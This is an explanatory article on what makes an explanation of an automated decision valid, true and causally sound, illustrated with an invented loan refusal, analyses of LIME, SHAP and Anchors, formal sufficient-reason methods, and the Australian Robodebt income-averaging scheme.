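# Valid, true and causally sound explanations of system outcomes

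## What are the three tests of an explanation?

An explanation of an outcome is an account of why it occurred. When a lender's computer refuses a loan, a monitoring system raises an alarm or a website goes down, someone usually explains why, and increasingly a language model writes the explanation. People then act on it by appealing, paying off a debt, replacing a part or disciplining a colleague. A bad explanation leads them to do the wrong thing, and it can be bad in three ways that are easy to confuse. The stated reason may not lead to the outcome, it may be false, or it may be true and normally lead to the outcome but have played no role this time.

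In philosophy of science, an explanation has two parts. The *explanandum* is the outcome to be explained, and the *explanans* is the set of statements offered to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* quotes both definitions from a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. An explanans usually includes statements that people leave unstated. For example, "Your debts are too high" depends on a rule about how high is too high, and that rule is part of the explanans even when the lender's letter omits it.

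An explanation is *valid* when the outcome could not have been otherwise if the explanans were true. The explanans need not actually be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with absurd premises: all toasters are golden, and all golden things are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

An explanation is *true* when every statement in the explanans is true. Whether a statement is true depends on what it is about. If a lender's file shows an income of 2,000 that the applicant no longer earns, "the file shows 2,000" is true but "she earns 2,000" is false. Whether a claim about how the lender's model treats an income of 2,000 is true depends on the model, not on what she earns.

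An explanation is *causally sound* when the stated reason helped to produce this particular outcome. It is not enough that the reason often leads to refusals, or that it would have led to this refusal if something else had not caused it first. The reason must have been in place before the outcome and able to affect it.

In logic, an argument is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. This is a weaker requirement than causal soundness because it doesn't mention causes or times. A logically sound argument can therefore cite a reason that had nothing to do with what happened, a problem philosophers of science have long discussed. The three tests draw on logic, the philosophy of explanation, the theory of causation and explainable AI research. No founding text presents them together, and they are grouped here for convenience.

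### One refusal, five explanations

An invented case shows how an explanation can pass one test and fail another. Ana earns 2,000 a month and pays 900 a month on debts, so her debt ratio is 45%. When she applies for a loan, the lender's system first checks her file for a payslip. If there is none, it refuses the file and stops. If there is one, it applies the next rule, which refuses any debt ratio over 40%. The lender also has a rule that refuses any file with a fraud flag. Ana's payslip is missing, and the system refuses her at 10:00. At 10:05, a fraud flag appears on her file.

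The explanandum is that the lender refused Ana's application. Suppose five employees each offer her a reason.

The explanation "Your income is 2,000" is true, but the refusal does not follow from it. No rule depends on income alone, and an applicant with the same income, a payslip, no flag and debts of 300 a month would pass every check.

The explanation "Your debt ratio is 55%" is valid but false, because the applicant's ratio is not 55%. It is valid because the refusal follows from the stated ratio. A file with that ratio fails the first check if the payslip is missing and the second if it is there, so this lender refuses everyone above 40%.

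The explanation "Your debt ratio is 45%" now has the right number, and 45% guarantees a refusal just as 55% would. But the system stopped before it reached the ratio rule, so it never compared 45 with 40. The ratio did not cause this refusal, although it would have caused one if the payslip had been there.

The employee explains the refusal by saying, "Your file carries a fraud flag." That is true by the time the employee looks, and the lender does refuse flagged files. But the explanation passes the first two tests only because it leaves out the times. The lender refused the application at 10:00 and the flag arrived at 10:05, so the flag cannot have caused the refusal.

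The explanation "Your payslip was missing" passes all three tests. The lender refuses every file without a payslip, Ana's file had none, and the check for a payslip ran and ended the process.

| Explanation | Valid? | True of the facts? | Causally sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her income is 2,000 | No | Yes | No: the system never got as far as her income |
| Her debt ratio is 55% | Yes | No | No: she has no such ratio |
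| Her debt ratio is 45% | Yes | Yes | No: the ratio rule never ran |
| Her file carries a fraud flag | Yes | Yes | No: the flag came five minutes late |
| Her payslip was missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the mistakes cost her

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes three aims for explaining an automated decision to the person it affects. The explanation should help the person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show what could change to get a better result next time. Each wrong explanation in Ana's case fails these aims differently.

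If she hears that her income is 2,000, she has nothing to contest, since the figure is right. She may conclude that the lender has a minimum income and look for better-paid work. A rise to 2,250 would bring her ratio down to 40%, but the system would still refuse her because a payslip is missing.

She can contest the 55% figure by proving that she pays 900, not 1,100, but she will still be refused even if she wins. She will probably blame whoever typed in the numbers, or suspect that someone else's debt is on her record.

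The correct 45% figure is worse in one respect, because it contains no error for her to find. She blames her own borrowing. She cuts her payments by 100 a month to reach the limit, which might take a year, and applies again without a payslip.

If the explanation cites the fraud flag, she contests an accusation of fraud. She may blame the bank or an identity thief, and spend weeks clearing a flag that did not contribute to the refusal.

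The submissions that *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed describe an explanation as necessary before a person can contest a decision, because it gives them grounds for doing so. If Ana is given a wrong explanation, she has the wrong grounds for contesting the decision.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) warns that when several explanations exist, whoever provides them can choose among them to shift blame or evade responsibility. After 10:05, Ana's lender has three reasons to choose from that are valid and true of the facts: the ratio, the flag and the payslip. Suppose Ana did upload her payslip and the lender's web form lost it. "Your payslip was missing" is still true of the file, and could prompt Ana to ask where the payslip went. "Your debt ratio is 45%" puts the fault on Ana and gives her no reason to ask about the payslip. Only the causal test separates the three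 reasons. The CFPB, the US federal consumer-finance regulator, similarly says in its official interpretation of the credit rules that the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

Even an accurate reason can lead people to blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that when a system gives reasons for its decisions, people may hold it responsible and lose sight of the humans behind it. Ana might be angry with "the computer" for refusing her over a missing payslip, although someone at the lender decided that a missing document should lead to refusal rather than a reminder.

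The correct explanation does not get Ana the loan either. When she sends the payslip, her file is complete, so the ratio rule runs for the first time and the system refuses her for her 45% ratio, unless the fraud flag has already stopped her. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies this problem in explanations that language models write for denied requests. It calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the features it cites would flip the decision while the request itself stays the same. This is different from logical validity. Neither the missing payslip nor the 45% ratio meets this standard. At 10:00 Ana would have needed both a payslip and debt payments of no more than 800 a month, and since 10:05 she also needs someone to remove the flag.

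*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) lists questions an explanation might answer, including what the main factors in a decision were and whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. For Ana, the main factor was the payslip, but supplying it would have changed only the reason for refusal. To be useful, a lender should tell her both the cause and the remaining obstacles, and label them as such.

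An answer can also pass the tests without helping anyone understand the outcome. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank that tells a refused applicant that the algorithm output a "no". They grant that this may be a reason for the denial but liken it to telling a child "because I said so". If the algorithm's output alone determines which letter the bank sends, the answer is valid, true and causally sound, but the applicant understands no more than before.

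### Explanation and justification

A supervisor reviewing Ana's file can still use the 45% ratio to judge whether the refusal was right. The lender does not lend above 40%, so refusal was correct under its policy, whichever check produced it. This is a *justification*, a reason why an outcome is right or permitted, which need not be the reason why it happened.

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same distinction. A justification is meant to show why a decision is good, and it need not describe the actual decision-making process. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions, "why did this behavior manifest?" and "why is this behavior correct?" Everyday English conflates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that to explain why one made a certain decision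 can simply mean to justify it. "Why did you refuse me?" is ambiguous in this way, so a lender that replies with the ratio can claim to have answered.

Legal writers sometimes connect explanation and justification more closely. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification. The explanation gives the main factors that led to the decision, and the justification adds why the decision is right and just. By that definition, the 45% ratio would not fully justify Ana's refusal, because it leaves out what led to it. The looser usage seems better here, because the ratio shows that the refusal complied with policy even though the ratio did not cause it.

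People can also challenge a justification on grounds unrelated to causes. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates the actual decision from the correct one, where "correct" means only that the decision fits the decision maker's own norms. Those norms may be bad, so Ana could accept every fact about her file and still argue that a 40% limit is too strict.

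Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, thinks that a refused borrower needs a justification. He says people don't expect a judge to report which neurons fired during a case; they expect the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. He thinks a bank should offer the same instead of a table of model weights. This is a fair complaint about unreadable technical output. But Ana's lender could write her a flawless justification from the ratio, citing the policy and showing the arithmetic, and she would still reapply without her payslip. Górski himself wants consumers to learn what allows them to take relevant action, and by that standard the justification must also include the cause.

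### Plausible and faithful

Ana would probably find the 45% ratio the easiest reason to believe. Most people know that banks turn away applicants with heavy debts, whereas a missing payslip sounds like a pretext. In research on explainable AI, an explanation is *plausible* when it convinces the person who hears it, and *faithful* when it correctly describes how the model reached its output. The ratio is plausible but unfaithful. A system log entry with an error code for an empty document field would be faithful but would do little to convince Ana.

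Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate plausible explanations with faithful ones. They describe a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on examples of textual explanations, writes an explanation for it. The explanation may read very well, but nothing guarantees that it matches how the system made the decision. They then imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no cue to distrust it.

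In their view, asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Usefulness does not test faithfulness either. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights appear with correct answers, but the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answer.

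*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that developers and the people who ask for explanations may want different things. The people asking want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. A developer who optimises for plausibility is working on persuasion. Language models make the problem worse because they write so fluently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a fluent, coherent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that influenced the output, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on these models has put too much emphasis on plausibility.

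Plausibility is not one of the three tests, but faithfulness overlaps with two of them. A faithful explanation has to be true of the model and name what the model actually used, but it does not have to be true of the world. If a clerk had typed Ana's income as 200 and a model had refused her for it, "the model refused you because it read your income as 200" would be faithful even though she earns 2,000. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no matter for complex models, since an explanation that a human can read is an approximation and loses something. They call for degrees of faithfulness instead. The table of Ana's case can use "yes" and "no" because her lender's system consists of a few rules in a known order.

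## Does the outcome follow from the stated reason?

Ana's lender applies a few written rules, so anyone who reads them can see which reasons guarantee a refusal. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody wrote down, so checking a reason against it takes more work, but the test is the same. The model's inputs are called *features*, and an explanation of a prediction usually names a few of them with their values, for example "because you have a past default". The explanation is valid if those values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. The model counts as part of the explanans, as the 40% rule did for Ana.

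### Minimal sufficient reasons

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or if the applicant has a high income and no past default. It refuses everyone else. Ben has a past default, a low income and no guarantor, so the model refuses him. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant:

| | High income, no default | High income, default | Low income, no default | Low income, default |
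|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| No guarantor | Approved | Refused | Refused | Refused (Ben) |

The explanation "because of your past default" is invalid, because four of the eight kinds of applicant have a default and the model approves the two with a guarantor. The lack of a guarantor is also not enough on its own, because the model approves a high earner with a clean record and no guarantor. "Because you have a past default and no guarantor" is valid, since the model refuses both kinds of applicant who fit that description, whatever their income.

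A *minimal sufficient reason* is a valid reason with nothing to spare: take any part away and the guarantee goes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, define it formally. Let κ be the model, v the input to explain and c the output that κ gives for v. A set X of features is sufficient when

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = c

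and it is minimal when no smaller set inside X also meets this condition. The same notion has several names. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) uses "abductive explanation", and *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) lists "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" as alternatives. "PI" stands for prime implicant, a term from logic for a set of conditions that makes a formula true and contains no condition it could do without.

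A simple procedure finds such a reason. It starts with all of Ben's features and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the refusal. If it starts with the default, it ends with "low income and no guarantor", since dropping either of those would remove the guarantee. If it starts with income, it ends with "past default and no guarantor". Both answers are correct, and there are no others, because a guarantor would have outweighed the default and the low income together. Ben therefore can't tell from a reason's validity whether it led to the refusal.

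The same analysis shows that the outcome would have changed if Ben had found a guarantor, or if he had had both a high income and a clean record. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a minimal set of features whose change can flip the output a *contrastive explanation*, and they describe a duality between contrastive explanations and minimal sufficient reasons. Every explanation of one kind shares at least one feature with every explanation of the other, so a program that has listed all of one kind can work out all of the other.

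### What LIME, SHAP and Anchors compute

Most explanations of predictions come from faster methods that only need to run the model on chosen inputs. Three of the best known are LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and Ben's case is small enough to apply each of them by hand.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and reports the formula's coefficients as the features' scores. If all eight kinds of applicant count equally, without this weighting, and a refusal is 1 and an approval 0, the best-fitting formula starts at −0.25 and adds 0.75 for having no guarantor, 0.25 for a low income and 0.25 for a default. For Ben it gives exactly 1. For a high earner with a clean record and no guarantor it gives 0.5, although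 the model approves that applicant. The formula is an approximation, so nothing about the model's output follows strictly from it. Results also depend on which altered copies count as close, and *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (2021) points out that nobody knows the correct definition of that neighbourhood. It also cites an experiment by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which LIME's explanations for two very close inputs differed greatly.

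SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, borrows the *Shapley value* from game theory, a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. The features are the members. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

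where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, reveal the features one at a time, credit each with the change it makes to the average output, and average the credits over all possible orders. For yes-or-no features, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) takes the plain average over every way of filling in the unrevealed ones, and Ben's scores follow from that. With nothing revealed, the model refuses three of the eight kinds of applicant, an average of 0.375. Learning that Ben has no guarantor raises the average to 0.75, his low income then raises it to 1, and his default adds nothing. Over all six orders, the missing guarantor scores about 0.46 and the low income and the default about 0.08 each.

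These scores add up to the 0.625 difference between Ben's refusal and the average, but they don't identify any condition that guarantees the refusal. Ben can't tell from them that his default and his low income are interchangeable, or that the two together would not have led to a refusal if he had had a guarantor. The scores are also easy to misread as advice. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that a positive SHAP score need not mean that raising the feature raises the prediction. In its tests on a task of this sort, a simulated user was right 52% to 65% of the time with SHAP and at least 93% with LIME. People given SHAP scores generally did no better than guessing, while some of those given LIME scores did well. LIME's slopes describe what happens when a feature changes slightly, so an explanation without a guarantee can still suit a particular task.

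Anchors, which LIME's creators published in 2018, comes closest to testing validity, because its output is an if-then rule. A rule's *precision* is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same model output as the original input. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early version of the method, which estimates precision by sampling and looks for the shortest rule with high precision. The paper notes that a long enough rule is always perfectly precise, because eventually only the original input satisfies it. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the later version picks the rule that covers the most inputs among those that reach a chosen precision with high probability.

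Suppose the precision threshold is 95%, and 96% of the lender's applicants without a guarantor have a low income or a default. The rule "no guarantor" then meets the threshold. It is shorter than either of Ben's minimal sufficient reasons and covers more people, so Anchors would select it over them. Yet the remaining 4% get their loans without a guarantor.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev invent an example in which the outcome doesn't follow from the stated reason. A bank tells Clive that it refused him because he is aged 30 to 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000, but it gives his friend Bessie the same reasons for approving her. A valid reason guarantees the outcome, so if Clive's were valid, the bank would refuse everyone in those age and income ranges, including Bessie.

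### Searching for counterexamples

Anyone with access to a model's internals can check whether such conflicts are possible. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translated models into logical constraints. They then used a solver, a program that finds values satisfying such constraints, to search for an input that fits the explanation but gets a different output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the explanation is valid.

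The paper's small demonstration uses a model that sorts animals into classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gives as the reason that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The toad has no tail, which raises its amphibian score, and no venom, which lowers its reptile score. With only one of these differences, the model would still have classified the toad as a reptile. A valid reason for the viper's classification is longer: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

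The main experiment used *boosted trees*, models that add up the results of many small decision trees, with 50 trees for each class. The five datasets covered people's incomes, loans, credit risk and reoffending. The researchers explained every distinct record with both LIME and Anchors, then searched for a counterexample to each explanation. They even set the number of features LIME would name to match the length of a valid minimal reason.

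| Dataset | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Anchors explanations with a counterexample | Average length, Anchors | Average length, minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
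| German (credit risk) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lengths of the explanations help account for the failures. On the German credit data, the minimal sufficient reasons contained nine features on average. Even the shortest valid reasons, which took longer to find, averaged 6.3, while Anchors' explanations contained about two. On the lending data, one or two features were usually enough to determine the outcome, and Anchors' explanations were nearly always valid. Some explanations were instead too long. On the COMPAS data, 20.6% of LIME's explanations were valid but contained features that the researchers could remove.

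A figure of 99.7% means that almost every explanation had at least one counterexample among all possible inputs, not that the explanations failed for 99.7% of people. The solver's counterexample may be a combination of values that no real applicant has. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev go too far when they cite the figure as the frequency of situations like Bessie and Clive's. LIME and Anchors also come with no guarantee that their explanations hold for every input. Still, the study shows that a reader who takes "because of A and B" to mean "A and B guarantee it" will usually be wrong about models like these.

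*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested Anchors more fairly, by measuring how often its explanations held. The classifier had to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and the researchers used a statistical model of such images to fill in the pixels an explanation left open. The classifier kept its answer much less often than the 95% of the time that Anchors was meant to achieve. This is partly due to how the pixels were filled in, because a rule's precision always depends on which inputs one expects.

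### Recent results on SHAP

The 2019 study left out SHAP, but later work criticises SHAP more severely. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) collects cases in which SHAP gives a score of zero to the only feature that matters. The simplest is a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1, whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, and changing the second makes no difference.

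SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. With nothing fixed, the average output is 0.75. Fixing the first feature raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If the second feature is fixed first, the average rises to 1.25, and fixing the first feature then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25 that cancels the gain. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes the general method, which is to choose the model's outputs for inputs that have no bearing on this prediction so that the averages take whatever values one likes. Létoffé and colleagues show that the problem also affects models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, so it doesn't come from the sudden jumps in the small example.

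The zero correctly measures how far the feature moves the average, which is what SHAP calculates. Many people misread it as "this feature did not matter", and a customer who sees a zero next to the deciding feature has no way to tell that this reading is wrong.

Constructed cases can't show how often this happens in practice. Létoffé and colleagues therefore built an alternative, nuSHAP, which keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output and to 0 otherwise. For Ben, nuSHAP gives two-thirds to the missing guarantor and one-sixth each to the low income and the default, the same order as SHAP. On real data the orders often differed. The researchers compared the top five features on eleven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on the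 income data and 0 on images of handwritten digits.

They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods. The iris figure and another of 0.70 don't fit that description, and disagreement with nuSHAP counts against SHAP only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard. The findings also aren't independent, since Marques-Silva is an author of both this work and the 2019 study. *Shapley Revisited*, which comes from database research, does recognise theoretical drawbacks in SHAP and suggests other measures that might address them. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP, which seems reasonable where a conclusion depends on a feature's low score.

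### How far exact methods reach

There is little need to approximate a reason when the exact one can be computed quickly, as it can for some models. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reported in 2022 that programs could quickly find a minimal sufficient reason for decision trees and several other simple model types. Finding one for a large collection of trees is hard in theory but manageable in practice, and exact methods had even been faster than Anchors on random forests. For neural networks, exact methods still worked only at small sizes.

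Two recent papers have extended that limit. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and refines it only as needed. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes safe outer bounds on the network's possible outputs, which lets it discard many irrelevant pixels at once. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the leading exact method took 57 seconds to find a reason of about 160 pixels, while *FAME* took 6 seconds to find one of 122. On a network for traffic signs, the time fell from 185 seconds to 7. On another traffic-sign network, however, *FAME*'s reasons were slightly longer than the exact method's. Because the bounds are conservative, a reason may also include unnecessary pixels, and removing them takes another run of the slow method. Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe to be the first formal explanations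 for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network on which exact methods alone are still impractical.

These guarantees are much narrower than the one in Ben's case. They hold only if the other pixels stay within 0.05 of their original values for the digits, and within 0.01 for the traffic signs. A valid reason here means only that changes this small elsewhere in the image won't change the answer, so a different image with the same 122 pixels might not be classified as a 7.

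A proof can also be wrong because the program that produces it has errors. In 2025 Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported wrong answers from PyXAI, a toolkit for exact explanations of tree models. In *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, PyXAI's developers admit one error, in how the program handled tied votes among the trees of a random forest, and say they have fixed it. They attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in how the two groups define a reason. In their example, a model approves a medicine for a 25-year-old who has not had a certain vaccine. The critics' definition gives the reason "age is 25", while PyXAI's gives "over 5 and not over 30", which also guarantees the answer and covers more patients. A doctor who knows that children must not have the medicine would spot the model's mistake from the age range but not from "25".

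### Soundness and completeness

Sufficiency applies to sets of feature values, but explanations take other forms. An output cannot follow from a SHAP score, for example. *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) proposes two properties that cover three forms: feature importance, counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the output) and rules. Explaining is *sound* if the explanations match the model's behaviour. It is *complete* if explanations can be given for the model's outputs on any inputs. The paper defines at least one metric for each property and each form, so an explanation can be more or less correct.

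"Soundness" here means that an explanation matches the model's inputs and outputs, which differs from both logical and causal soundness. "The model refuses everyone with a default and no guarantor" is sound in this sense, whichever feature caused the outcome in Ben's case. "Completeness" also has more than one meaning. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) uses it for how well an explanation generalises to other cases, while Singh and colleagues use it to mean that every case has an explanation. Minimal sufficient reasons are complete in Singh and colleagues' sense, because the full list of an input's values always guarantees its output, and removing unneeded values from that list eventually leaves a minimal reason.

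A rule's soundness is close to validity measured on a scale. The rule "The model refuses people with a default" holds for two of the four kinds of applicant it covers, so a simple metric would score it one half. A yes-or-no test would reject both this rule and one that holds in 99 cases out of 100.

### Objections to requiring a guarantee

Exact reasons can be too long to use. Nobody can take in 122 pixels as a reason, and nine features is a lot for a letter about a loan. Models regarded as easy to interpret have a similar problem. In a decision tree, the answers along the path to a decision form a valid reason, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments in which often more than 80% of a tree's paths contained unnecessary steps. Removing those steps shortens the reason, but if the shortest valid reason has six parts, an explanation with fewer parts can't guarantee the outcome.

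A guarantee over every possible input may also cover inputs that never occur. Suppose no guarantor will back someone with a past default. Then the two approved kinds of applicant with a default never occur, and "because of your past default" becomes valid for everyone who could actually apply. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that ignoring such limits is a weakness of exact methods and point to early work on including them. PyXAI already uses rules about which combinations are possible, but each rule becomes a premise of the explanation. If a charity starts to guarantee loans for people with past defaults, Ben's short reason stops being valid even though the model hasn't changed.

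One could also accept a reason from which the outcome nearly always follows. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* uses this weaker standard, as does earlier work on sets of features that keep the output the same with a chosen probability. The resulting reasons are shorter, but not necessarily easier to compute. Finding the best such set exactly is so hard in theory that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider it impractical for most models, although a relaxed version is fast for decision trees.

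Whether 95% is enough depends on the use. A developer who wants to know which features drive a group of refusals loses little if the rule has a few exceptions. The exceptions matter more to Ben, because the 4% of applicants without a guarantor who are exceptions are the ones with high incomes and clean records. If the lender tells him only that he has no guarantor, he learns one way to get the loan but not that a better income and a clean record would also have got it.

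## Can a valid explanation be false?

A valid explanation can be false. The explanation that gave Ana's debt ratio as 55% was valid but false, and she could have corrected the figure with a bank statement. Other false explanations are harder to correct. An explanation can be wrong about the facts of someone's case, how a model works, or the world that the model's training data came from. It can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

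### Robodebt and the facts of the case

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid social security benefits. Under the scheme, the government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money between 2015 and 2019, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined it, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the inquiry's account of how it worked.

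The tax office gave the Department of Human Services the yearly income that employers had reported for each person. The department automatically compared this with what the person had declared while on benefit. If the figures differed, it asked the person to go online and explain why. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights under review. In any fortnight where the average was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the department assumed it had overpaid and raised a debt.

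In an invented example of what can go wrong, Maya earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of 26,000, and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The benefit is 600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income over 200. Maya correctly declares no income while on benefit, and the tax record correctly shows 26,000 for the year.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
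|---|---|---|
| What Maya earned | 2,000 | 0 |
| What averaging gives | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit due on the average | No claim made | 200 |

On the averaged figures, Maya received 400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes 5,200. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would raise the debt to 5,720. The arithmetic is right. If Maya had earned 1,000 in every fortnight, the department would have overpaid her by 5,200. But she earned nothing in the fortnights for which she claimed benefit, so she owes nothing.

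The debt also depends on the dates Maya's employer reported, because the system often averaged income over the reported employment period. If the employer reported the six months Maya worked, the average would be 2,000 for those months and nothing afterwards, and there would be no debt. The false debt arises if the employer reported the whole financial year instead. Correct dates would not have helped someone who claimed a part benefit while working irregular shifts, because the average would still have been wrong for most fortnights.

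The department could not have found the error by rechecking the two records it compared. Someone who earned 1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claimed benefit in 13 of them and declared nothing would have the same yearly income and declarations as Maya, but would really owe 5,200. Only evidence about individual fortnights could distinguish the two cases.

Whether the department's explanation is true also depends on which outcome it explains. "We raised a debt because your average income was 1,000 a fortnight" is true and describes what happened inside the system. "You owe us 5,200 because you earned 1,000 a fortnight while on benefit" is valid but false. The lender had refused Ana whatever reason anyone gave, but here the debt does not exist, so the false reason supports a false conclusion.

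In Austaxpolicy, Professor Whiteford, who analysed the averaging for the Royal Commission, writes that it effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This assumption was unlikely to hold for the people the scheme targeted. It poorly describes people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. According to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he warned about the problem in 2017 and thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

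Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real income. That agreement was evidence for the premise. Under Robodebt, the system applied the average automatically whenever it had no other information that the department accepted.

### How people had to disprove their debts

In its letters, the department asked people to disprove the claim or pay, according to LSJ, a legal journal. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had contacted recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers. Now recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for earnings from as much as five years earlier, though nobody had told them at the time that they would need it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice,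 requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have demanded the missing bank statements and payslips, and that it gave people few ways to find out why they had a debt. Like the presumption in some courts that a computer was working correctly, Robodebt put the burden of proof on the side with less access to the evidence.

Even people with evidence could fail to overturn a debt. In testimony reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), a casual worker told a parliamentary committee that the benefits office had told them to guess their fortnightly earnings because their shifts were unpredictable. The office later raised a large debt against the worker, who sent in payslips, but these made no difference. A whistle-blower inside the agency said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided.

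When the Ombudsman questioned the scheme in 2018, officials answered that averaging used the best available evidence and applied only to people who had not taken the chance to supply their own. That is a reason to use an average to prompt further questions, but it does not support a debt, because failing to answer a letter is not evidence of which fortnights someone worked. The penalty also assumed that the person had failed to report a change in income, whereas Maya had reported everything correctly. Legal advice within the government seems to have assumed that any debt produced by averaging also proved a failure to report, which the Royal Commission called "an extraordinary assumption".

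Early on, the results of the department's pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging income. In Deanna Amato's case against the Commonwealth, Justice Davies later ordered, with both sides' consent, that averaged income alone is not enough to establish a debt. The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

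The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later extended it to five more years. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, which brought the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion. The money is due before the end of 2026, and *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) reports that the government plans to exempt it from tax and benefit income tests. In August, the class action's funder went to the appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

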